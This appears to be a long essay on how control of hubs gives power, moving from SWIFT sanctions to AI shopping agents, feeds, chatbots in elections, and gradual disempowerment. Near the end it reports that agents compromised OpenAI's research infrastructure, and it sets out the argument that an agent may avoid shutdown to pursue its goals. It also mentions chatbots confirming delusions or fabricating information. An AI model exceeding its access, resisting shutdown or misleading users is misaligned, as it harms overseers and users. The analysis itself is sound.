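Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a government to use a hub for coercion. It needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic institutions that can use this authority, such as suitable laws and an agency to enforce them. The European Union easily meets the first condition for SWIFT, but Farrell and Newman thought it met the second poorly. Its financial regulation was fragmented, and it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office.

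### Six requests to a neutral organisation

SWIFT's stated aim, to carry its members' messages without taking sides, hardly changed over thirty years. Its response to outsiders varied a good deal:

| Year | What outsiders wanted | Legal pressure on SWIFT | What SWIFT did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Data to trace illegal money | None | Refused |
| 2001 | Data to trace terrorists' money | US subpoenas | Supplied the data |
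| 2012 | Disconnection of Iranian banks | EU regulation and a threat of US sanctions | Disconnected them |
| 2014 | Disconnection of Russia and Israel | None | Refused |
| 2018 | Disconnection of Iranian banks again | Threat of US sanctions, while the EU objected | Suspended some of them |
| 2022 | Disconnection of Russian banks | EU regulation | Disconnected those the EU named |

The 1992 request came from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. SWIFT told it to ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly ignore because it had opened a centre in the United States in 1980 to cope with growing traffic, and it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. SWIFT complied, but negotiated limits on what the Treasury could search for. The programme remained secret until *The New York Times*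 and other newspapers revealed it in 2006.

SWIFT then rearranged its network so that messages between European banks stayed in Europe. Once it finished, around the start of 2010, the United States needed an agreement with the EU to keep receiving European data. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010, and a revised one, with more safeguards, took effect that August. This is some of the best evidence for Farrell and Newman's first condition, because moving the records gave European politicians a say in US access to them even though the banks and their messages were the same as before.

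In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, demanded that SWIFT expel Iranian banks. A few days later a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT. SWIFT replied that it was neutral and would obey the law. In March the EU banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on a sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected 24 of them. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Many of the banks returned in January 2016, after a nuclear deal in which relief from the SWIFT ban had been one of Iran's main demands.

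In 2018 the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while the EU still supported it. No EU rule required SWIFT to act, yet in November it suspended certain Iranian banks. SWIFT describes this as a regrettable step to protect the stability of the financial system, while Farrell and Newman describe it as a response to the threat of US sanctions. Their explanation is more convincing, since SWIFT had rejected other calls for disconnection and had said that it would not cut institutions off on its own initiative because of political pressure (Swift, 2014). The episode suggests that the ability to punish a hub can matter as much as formal authority over it.

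After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian institutions, which it did on 12 March (Swift, 2022). More followed in June. The first list left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of Russia's largest banks, mainly because Europe relied on Russian energy, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). The EU controlled access to the hub, but its dependence on Russia limited how far it would use that control.

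### Whose power was it?

SWIFT stood at the centre of a much larger network than the Medici did. The Medici used their position themselves, whereas governments used SWIFT's against its wishes. SWIFT's aims were much the same each time, so they cannot explain why it refused some of the six requests and granted others. The requests are not a controlled experiment, though, because governments presumably pass laws and issue subpoenas when they care most about an outcome.

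SWIFT would have had to disconnect the Iranian banks in March 2012 whether its board sympathised with Iran or detested it. Its managers had little say over whether Iranian banks could use the network, though they did negotiate the limits on the American searches and decide where to store the records.

The governments' aims, by contrast, mattered a great deal. In 2018 the American and European governments wanted opposite things from SWIFT. Any government that could compel SWIFT had the power to cut banks off, whatever its aims, but those aims determined whether it used the power and against whom. The founders had influenced which government could compel SWIFT when they chose Brussels, decades before anyone thought of disconnecting a country's banks.

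SWIFT's neutrality probably increased this power. In his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), the political scientist Drezner argues that companies and non-profit organisations arouse less suspicion than a government building the same network would. Banks in rival countries could join a Belgian cooperative without feeling that they were putting themselves under a foreign government's control, and the Bank of China joined in 1983.

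Drezner adds that networks like this existed for some time before anyone understood how to weaponise them. US Treasury officials at first resisted financial sanctions, which they thought would backfire, and were later surprised by how well the sanctions worked. Their ignorance may have been necessary, because it reassured future targets. SWIFT's position gave governments latent power for more than twenty years, and relying on the network seemed safer the longer they left that power unused.

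### Why the internet is different

The internet also has hubs, and many of them are in the United States. About 97% of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. A few American companies handle a huge share of the world's data.

The US government made full use of this for surveillance. The National Security Agency obtained records from technology companies and copied data from cables and exchange points. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called it "a home game for us". European governments spied too, but they had fewer hubs at home and relied on the US to share what it found.

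Yet the United States largely refrained from cutting other countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman explain this partly by their second condition. American law had left internet companies to regulate themselves, so the government had few means of ordering them to exclude anyone. In finance, by contrast, it could use American banks to police foreign ones.

They also say that successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests and values. This makes the comparison a weaker test of their theory, because a government that doesn't want to cut anyone off has little reason to create institutions for it. After September 2001, the government badly wanted information and soon acquired new legal powers to collect it. Domestic institutions therefore limit what a government can do at short notice, but over several years they partly reflect what it wants.

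### Does cutting someone off work?

Controlling a chokepoint is a reliable way to hurt a country by limiting what it gets, but a much less reliable way to change its behaviour. Drezner points out that the first Trump administration's financial sanctions had not won concessions from Iran or Venezuela. A hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion, because they need fewer allies and suffer less harm themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will give in. Relief from the SWIFT ban did help bring Iran to a deal in 2015, but Russia went on fighting after 2022.

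Some networks also lack a single point of control that a state could seize. Oil, for example, has many sellers and buyers. Drezner notes that Russia's attempts to use its gas pipelines against its neighbours had produced uneven results, and warns that people now describe almost anything as "weaponized".

The objection most relevant to SWIFT is that using a hub for coercion drives people away from it. In 1975, First National City Bank's ultimatum drove its partners to SWIFT. As in Emerson's playground, the hub loses power over anyone who finds an alternative.

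SWIFT is harder to bypass than MARTI was. Two banks gain little from a new link if the other banks they deal with stay on the old network, so many banks have to move together. Farrell and Newman expected pressure on the system to build slowly, and thought the greatest danger to American power would come if European allies built an alternative. Those allies have far more influence over the existing hubs than Russia or China does.

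### The alternatives in 2025 and 2026

China has gone furthest in building an alternative. Its central bank launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, in 2015 for payments in yuan. Unlike SWIFT, it moves money as well as messages. According to the Taiwanese news report *大陸力推替代跨境支付體系* (聯合新聞網), CIPS handled 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, over 40% more than the year before.

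Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* reports that new rules in early 2026 opened CIPS to other currencies. Two banks can settle a yuan payment through CIPS without an American bank, which removes one of the main places where the United States enforces sanctions. There were also reports that Iran might let some tankers through the Strait of Hormuz if they paid in yuan. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* reported that China was preparing to launch mBridge, a platform for payments in digital currencies, commercially.

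So far, these systems have grown alongside SWIFT without replacing it. Al Jazeera's *هل تنتهي هيمنة سويفت؟*, a July 2026 survey of the alternatives, puts SWIFT's traffic at more than 50 million messages a day, up from 44.8 million in 2022, and the value of the payments behind them at over $150 trillion a year. The value of payments through CIPS is about a sixth of that, and the two totals overlap because many CIPS payments have relied on SWIFT for their messages.

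SWIFT's statistics are a poor guide to how much business is leaving, since they omit payments that bypass the network. The yuan ranked between fourth and sixth among payment currencies in SWIFT's 2025 figures, but the governor of China's central bank said it was third once all channels were included. Payments that bypass SWIFT also weaken the panopticon effect, because governments that monitor the network cannot see them, and they probably include much of what those governments most want to see.

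Banks that use an alternative hub still depend on whoever controls it. A bank that moves from SWIFT to CIPS escapes exposure to European and American pressure but becomes exposed to the Chinese government, which has clear authority over the system and strong institutions for using it. If Drezner is right that state-run networks arouse suspicion, the government's control should slow the adoption of CIPS. A bank that belongs to both systems is in a better position, because neither side can isolate it completely.

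In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, SWIFT's head for Asia and the Pacific described plans for a smaller board with independent directors and a new council, intended partly to give Asia and developing countries a stronger voice (苏, 2026, *专访Swift亚太区总裁黄式进*). He also said that many Russian institutions still used SWIFT and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. The reform would leave SWIFT under Belgian and EU law, so a more diverse board would have to obey the same orders.

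### Chips and rare earths

The most advanced computer chips fit Farrell and Newman's account fairly well. Making them requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML wanted to sell the machines to China, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licences. As with SWIFT, the organisation at the hub wanted customers everywhere, and governments decided whom it could serve.

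The obstacle to finding an alternative is different, though. A rival to SWIFT is of little use until other banks join it. A Chinese lithography machine would be valuable even if only China used it, but China has difficulty building one. Farrell and Newman had already noted that an American ban on supplying the Chinese company ZTE prompted China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are a weaker match. China refines about nine tenths of them, so buyers depend on it as a supplier, but their dealings with one another don't normally pass through it. Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind of dependence from control of a network. Drezner writes that China weakened its own leverage in the long term by withholding rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute.

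Events in 2025 make that conclusion look too optimistic. In April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers had to halt production because, despite fifteen years of warning, they did not have enough alternatives. In October China announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths would also need its permission. This would have let it block trade between two other countries, much as a state that controls a chokepoint can. It suspended the October rules for a year in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

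## AI assistants and feeds that stand between people and their choices

AI shopping assistants and social media feeds select which sellers or writers reach a person, whereas SWIFT delivers a message to whichever bank the sender names. Suppose eight companies sell desk lamps, and a shopper asks an assistant for two suggestions. The other six companies will probably lose the sale, even if the assistant picked the two at random and has no stake in the result. The assistant is a broker between the shopper and all eight companies, although the shopper can still look for lamps without it.

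*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistance, where the system draws up a shortlist and the shopper chooses, from delegation, where the system selects one product and the shopper only approves the purchase. In the paper's theoretical model, even a correctly ranked shortlist can lead shoppers to worse choices. For example, a shopper who sees an excellent lamp next to a poor one may buy the excellent one. If an assistant instead shows the excellent lamp next to a good, cheaper one, the difference in price may stand out more than the difference in quality. Some shoppers then buy the cheaper lamp and lose more in quality than they save.

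### Eight products on a page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to measure how AI agents choose. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a shopper with no particular requirements. For each of eight categories, such as staplers and toothpaste, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

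From the agents' choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score $U_j$, where the chance that the agent picks product $j$ is:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

If the eight products differ only in their place on the page, only the effects of place matter. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and the second column adds 0.557, while the bottom right corner adds nothing. The agent is therefore $e^{1.781}$, or about 5.9, times as likely to pick the second product in the top row as the one in the bottom right corner. The same calculation gives these chances for every place:

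| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% |

If position made no difference, each position would get 12.5% of the choices. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by only about 17%. Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page, and when the researchers told them to ignore position.

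The agents also responded to things that ought to matter, preferring cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews. An "Overall Pick" badge, which a shop can award as it likes, raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Microsoft researchers in a simulated market where AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received.

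The order in which offers arrived strongly affected every model's choices, while position in the search results hardly mattered for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. The most balanced case was GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner in the mock shop but showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of this market's search results. This is probably because the shop's page contained everything the agent needed to decide, whereas in the market it had to write to businesses first. A position preference measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

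Taking the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm. Agents may also ignore better offers that arrive later, but the evidence for this is less direct. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

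Research from 2026 found similar effects, though not in the strongest current models. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that models such as GPT-4o still chose the first of two products too often. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the opening offer in a simulated market influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers. Such bias is common enough that *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's other preferences only after the model has been shown to be free of it.

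Training may remove the bias. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent dealt only with the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and never approached another buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent tried all three buyers before settling on one.

### What a quirk is worth to a seller

The effect on a seller's revenue depends on how many purchases go through agents. Suppose shoppers spend $M$ on eight identical lamps, and agents make a share $a$ of the purchases. People who shop for themselves buy all eight lamps equally often, and the agents pick a particular lamp with probability $q$. Its seller's revenue is:

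$$R = M\left[\frac{1-a}{8} + a\,q\right]$$

If $M$ is $1 million, the page never changes, and every agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4, two of the sellers earn:

| Share of purchases by agents | Top row, 2nd ($q$ = 27%) | Bottom row, 4th ($q$ = 4.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $139,500 | $117,000 |
| 50% | $197,500 | $85,000 |

When agents make only a tenth of the purchases, the well-placed seller earns 19% more than the badly placed one for the same lamp. If half the agents ran on GPT-4.1 instead, the well-placed seller's gain would be about half as large, because GPT-4.1 doesn't pick products more often for being in that position. If the shop shuffled the products on the page for every visit, the advantage would disappear.

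Nobody has good figures for the real value of $a$. Guo and colleagues cite data showing that visits to American retail websites from AI tools rose almost eightfold in a year by the 2025 holiday season, but from a modest base. A poll reported by Florida Politics found that about a quarter of Americans use AI to shop, but many of them presumably still choose the product themselves.

Sellers can adapt to an agent's habits. Allouah and colleagues showed a second AI system the sales of competing products and told it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three quarters of the tests, the new description made no measurable difference. In the rest, the product's market share usually rose sharply, in one case by 24 percentage points.

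Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of individual phrases by raising a product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time with any of six phrases, so the phrases looked about equally strong. Yet their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. One of the most valuable changes only reworded a fact, from 1 in 10 buyers returning the product to 9 out of 10 keeping it.

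Retailers are already rewriting their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations, according to Guo and colleagues. If they all do it equally well, their gains should largely cancel out. In a market like Microsoft's, sellers would have reason to spend money on faster replies rather than better food or workmanship.

### X's feed and political opinions

A social media feed is in a similar position between people who post and people who read. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study published in *Nature*, paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. One feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, X's algorithm added posts from other accounts and decided the order. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had used the algorithmic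 feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others:

| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Think the investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

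All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. Switching it on caused a small conservative shift, 0.12 standard deviations, on a combined index of opinions about policy and current news. Republicans and independents accounted for most of that shift. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their hostility to the other party.

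The algorithm favoured posts that attract a reaction. The average post in its feed had almost five times as many likes as one in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common, liberal posts 3% more common, and posts from news organisations 58% less common. People new to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

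An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. This suggests that the tilt does not depend on the owner's politics, though the two studies used different methods and neither shows that a different owner would have left the algorithm alone.

### Handing over judgement

Chatbots can influence people more directly than feeds can, because people ask them what to believe and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

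They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Conversations seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for this to happen. Severe cases looked like this:

- **Beliefs.** The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information.
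- **Value judgements.** The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot.
- **Actions.** The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

This potential is latent power, in the terms used for the department chair. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients know about their own health, whether or not the doctor ever misuses that position.

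Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people who had acted on false beliefs, and people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret taking advice often don't come back to say so. All these figures also depend on another Claude model's ratings of the conversations. Those ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time,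 but that is a fairly easy standard to meet on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more favourably than average. A company that trains a chatbot to win approval could therefore encourage people to hand over their judgement, without anyone there intending it. Such conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

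### Chatbots as election advisers

In an AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 21% of adults said they used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12% said they would use it to find out how to vote (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Another survey, which asked more broadly about searching for election information, found that two in five had used AI (AFP, *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*).

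NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary website.

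Estimates of the overall error rate vary widely. According to AFP, the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers about elections. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in only 5.1%. The two groups asked different questions and probably counted errors differently, so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined. When the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry and asked for the candidates closest to their views, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave a list. The voter had supplied the views, so this was not the same as telling someone what to believe, but a voter in a hurry is unlikely to notice if the list is wrong.

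### Error, influence and control

A chatbot's errors can be random, or they can consistently favor one side. Suppose 10,000 people each vote for the wrong one of two candidates because of a chatbot's mistake. If each mistake is equally likely to help either candidate, most of them cancel out, and the typical net effect is about $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100 votes. If all the mistakes help the same candidate, that candidate gains 10,000 votes. Copies of one chatbot are likely to repeat the same mistake, so their errors will cancel less than the random case assumes. Someone who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer also loses their vote, even if the errors cancel out overall.

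Bias in an AI assistant's answers can influence an election without anyone intending it. During Hungary's 2026 election, researchers gave ChatGPT a detailed profile of a voter whose views matched the opposition party Tisza's. It failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of the tests, but recognised views close to the rival party Fidesz's much more reliably. According to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had designed the bias. Tisza had grown quickly after 2024, so gaps in the training data may have been one cause. The researchers did not claim that the answers had changed the election result.

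The company that runs a system also has what Strange called structural power, because it can change which options the system favors. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. Probably nobody at Google meant to move customers from one set of sellers to another. But a company can also do this deliberately, and a few lines of instructions may be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed some shopping assistants to persuade, and later asked participants whether they had noticed any bias.

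Outsiders can also use the assistant's position. Digital Trends describes a candidate in Missouri who published a page of questions and answers, and chatbots then began to describe his policies more fully. A BBC journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false blog post about being the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating parts of it, but Claude was not.

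### Checking, switching and ignoring

Many people give chatbots little chance to influence their vote. In Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% of American adults were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and about 56% never used one to learn about politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that only 9% of undecided voters, who should be the easiest to sway, expected to consult a chatbot, compared with 15% of those voting Democratic and 17% of those voting Republican. In a survey that AFP reported, 60% of respondents had little or no trust in AI's impartiality about candidates, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*.

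Others use chatbots but keep some control. One voter in Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) would start with AI and then check other sources. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, recommends asking several models the same question and looking into any differences. Comparing the answers should expose one model's quirks, but not mistakes all the models share.

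Emerson's principle suggests that chatbots will have the most influence where voters have few alternatives. The few voters journalists interviewed fit this pattern. A Californian told Marketplace that AI might be useful for obscure elections, and NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) found people relying on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. These voters can check a registration deadline on an official website much more easily than they can notice that a chatbot has left out a candidate they have never heard of.

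## Whether an AI system can gain influence before it has motives of its own

Some researchers argue that AI systems could gain a great deal of influence without trying to, because organisations come to depend on them. An organisation that gives a whole job to an AI system may soon have no alternative, because the people who used to do the job leave and nobody trains new ones. A voter who distrusts a chatbot is less dependent on it, since they can still read about the candidates elsewhere.

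### From a cheap tool to a necessary one

Suppose that twenty caseworkers decide who gets housing benefit in a county.

1. An AI system can assess claims at a tenth of the cost and makes no more mistakes than the caseworkers, so the county gives it the job.
2. The job carries power. Thousands of tenants now depend on the system's decisions, as they used to depend on the caseworkers'.
3. The caseworkers retire or find other work, and the county trains nobody to replace them. After ten years, nobody there can assess a claim without the system.

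The system does the same work in the tenth year as in the first. In the first year, the county could have shut it down and lost a few days' work. By the tenth, a shutdown would leave some tenants unpaid for months. In Emerson's terms, the county has become more dependent on the system because it now has worse alternatives. The system has therefore gained influence without having any motives of its own beyond the task people gave it.

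The mechanics in the French tobacco factories had to hide the repair manuals to stay hard to replace, but here the county makes the system hard to replace by saving money on training.

None of these steps is inevitable. The system may prove unreliable, or the county may let it give advice but not make decisions. The county could also pay a few caseworkers to stay in practice. Even in the tenth year, the county could switch to a competing system, though it would still depend on AI.

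### Economy, state and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also as a side effect, because economies, states and cultures can't function without people. The paper suggests that the second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI systems did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

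For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people can therefore buy things because they work, and companies mostly make what people want to buy. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to cater to them.

Households can lose economic influence without becoming poorer in absolute terms. Suppose an economy's output grows from 100 to 400 while the share that households spend falls from 70% to 20%. Households then spend 80 instead of 70, but they determine only a fifth of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share fell to 10%, households would spend only 40. In the worst case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses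 outbid them for land and energy.

Companies may not feel free to stop this, because one that has a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, even before AI can do the work. In the county's case, young people might avoid training as caseworkers because they expect the job to disappear. The resulting shortage would give the county a reason to buy the system, so the third step can begin before the first.

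States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens less. Automated police and armies would also remove the people who might refuse orders. Elections could continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters between them.

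The comparison with oil is useful but doesn't show that democracy would collapse. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. It's harder to say how long they would last if the state also no longer needed people as soldiers or officials.

Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so an idea could spread because it suits those systems rather than people.

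Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Nobody planned this, and it did little harm. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is better evidence that models can preserve a cultural pattern than that culture doesn't need people.

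Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to correct an unhealthy economy, it can simply move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they lose some of their leverage over the government, because it no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments.

### How much people had handed over by autumn 2026

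AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of this process because they have the best systems and strong reasons to use them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Google DeepMind measured the share of code changes that its staff left entirely to an agent, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

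| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind: code changes left entirely to an agent | 7.5% | 11.9% |

OpenAI's percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged some of the increase may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose.

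Google has handed less of its coding to AI than its best-known statistic suggests. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* explains that AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute directly. A person also checks every change before release. Google CEO Sundar Pichai has called the 75% figure meaningless because AI now influences all the code the company touches (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

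People also still made most of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was a tiny part of their output. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited all its central ideas to people. Some described ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would lead in ideas for much longer.

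The first step has clearly happened at these companies, while the second has happened more for carrying out research than for directing it. There are also small signs of the third. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers who needed technical help. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The experts still work there and could start again.

OpenAI could also still take work back. In July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, on its latest models for two weeks. In August, new security rules for Astra-class models cut those models' use of computing power by 59% in a week. But researchers gave other models more computing power, which offset about 85% of the decline. Like a county that changes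 suppliers, OpenAI could restrict one system without doing much less work with AI.

Google's assessments differ on how much AI speeds up research. Google DeepMind's report, which relied partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, found no significant overall acceleration. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later credited recent gains to AI that helps improve AI, and said that people would continue to oversee the process (Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But even if a tool saves a company only a little time, the company can depend heavily on it if its staff have forgotten how to work without it.

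### The claim that capable agents will seek power

A more familiar argument about AI and power starts with motives. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. Money, information and computing power are similarly useful to agents with very different aims.

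In the power-seeking argument, an agent tries to get power because it sees that power would serve its goals. In the gradual argument, people give a system power whether or not it has any goals. A system could therefore end up with a great deal of power without ever seeking it, and seeking power doesn't guarantee getting any.

### Measuring the options a situation offers

Researchers on power-seeking have developed measures that don't depend on what a particular agent wants. The best known comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose model Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in detail. They define the POWER of a situation $s$ as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible goals:

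$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Each goal $R$ assigns a reward to every situation. $V^*_R$ is the total reward from the best course of action, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward for its present situation whatever it does next. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

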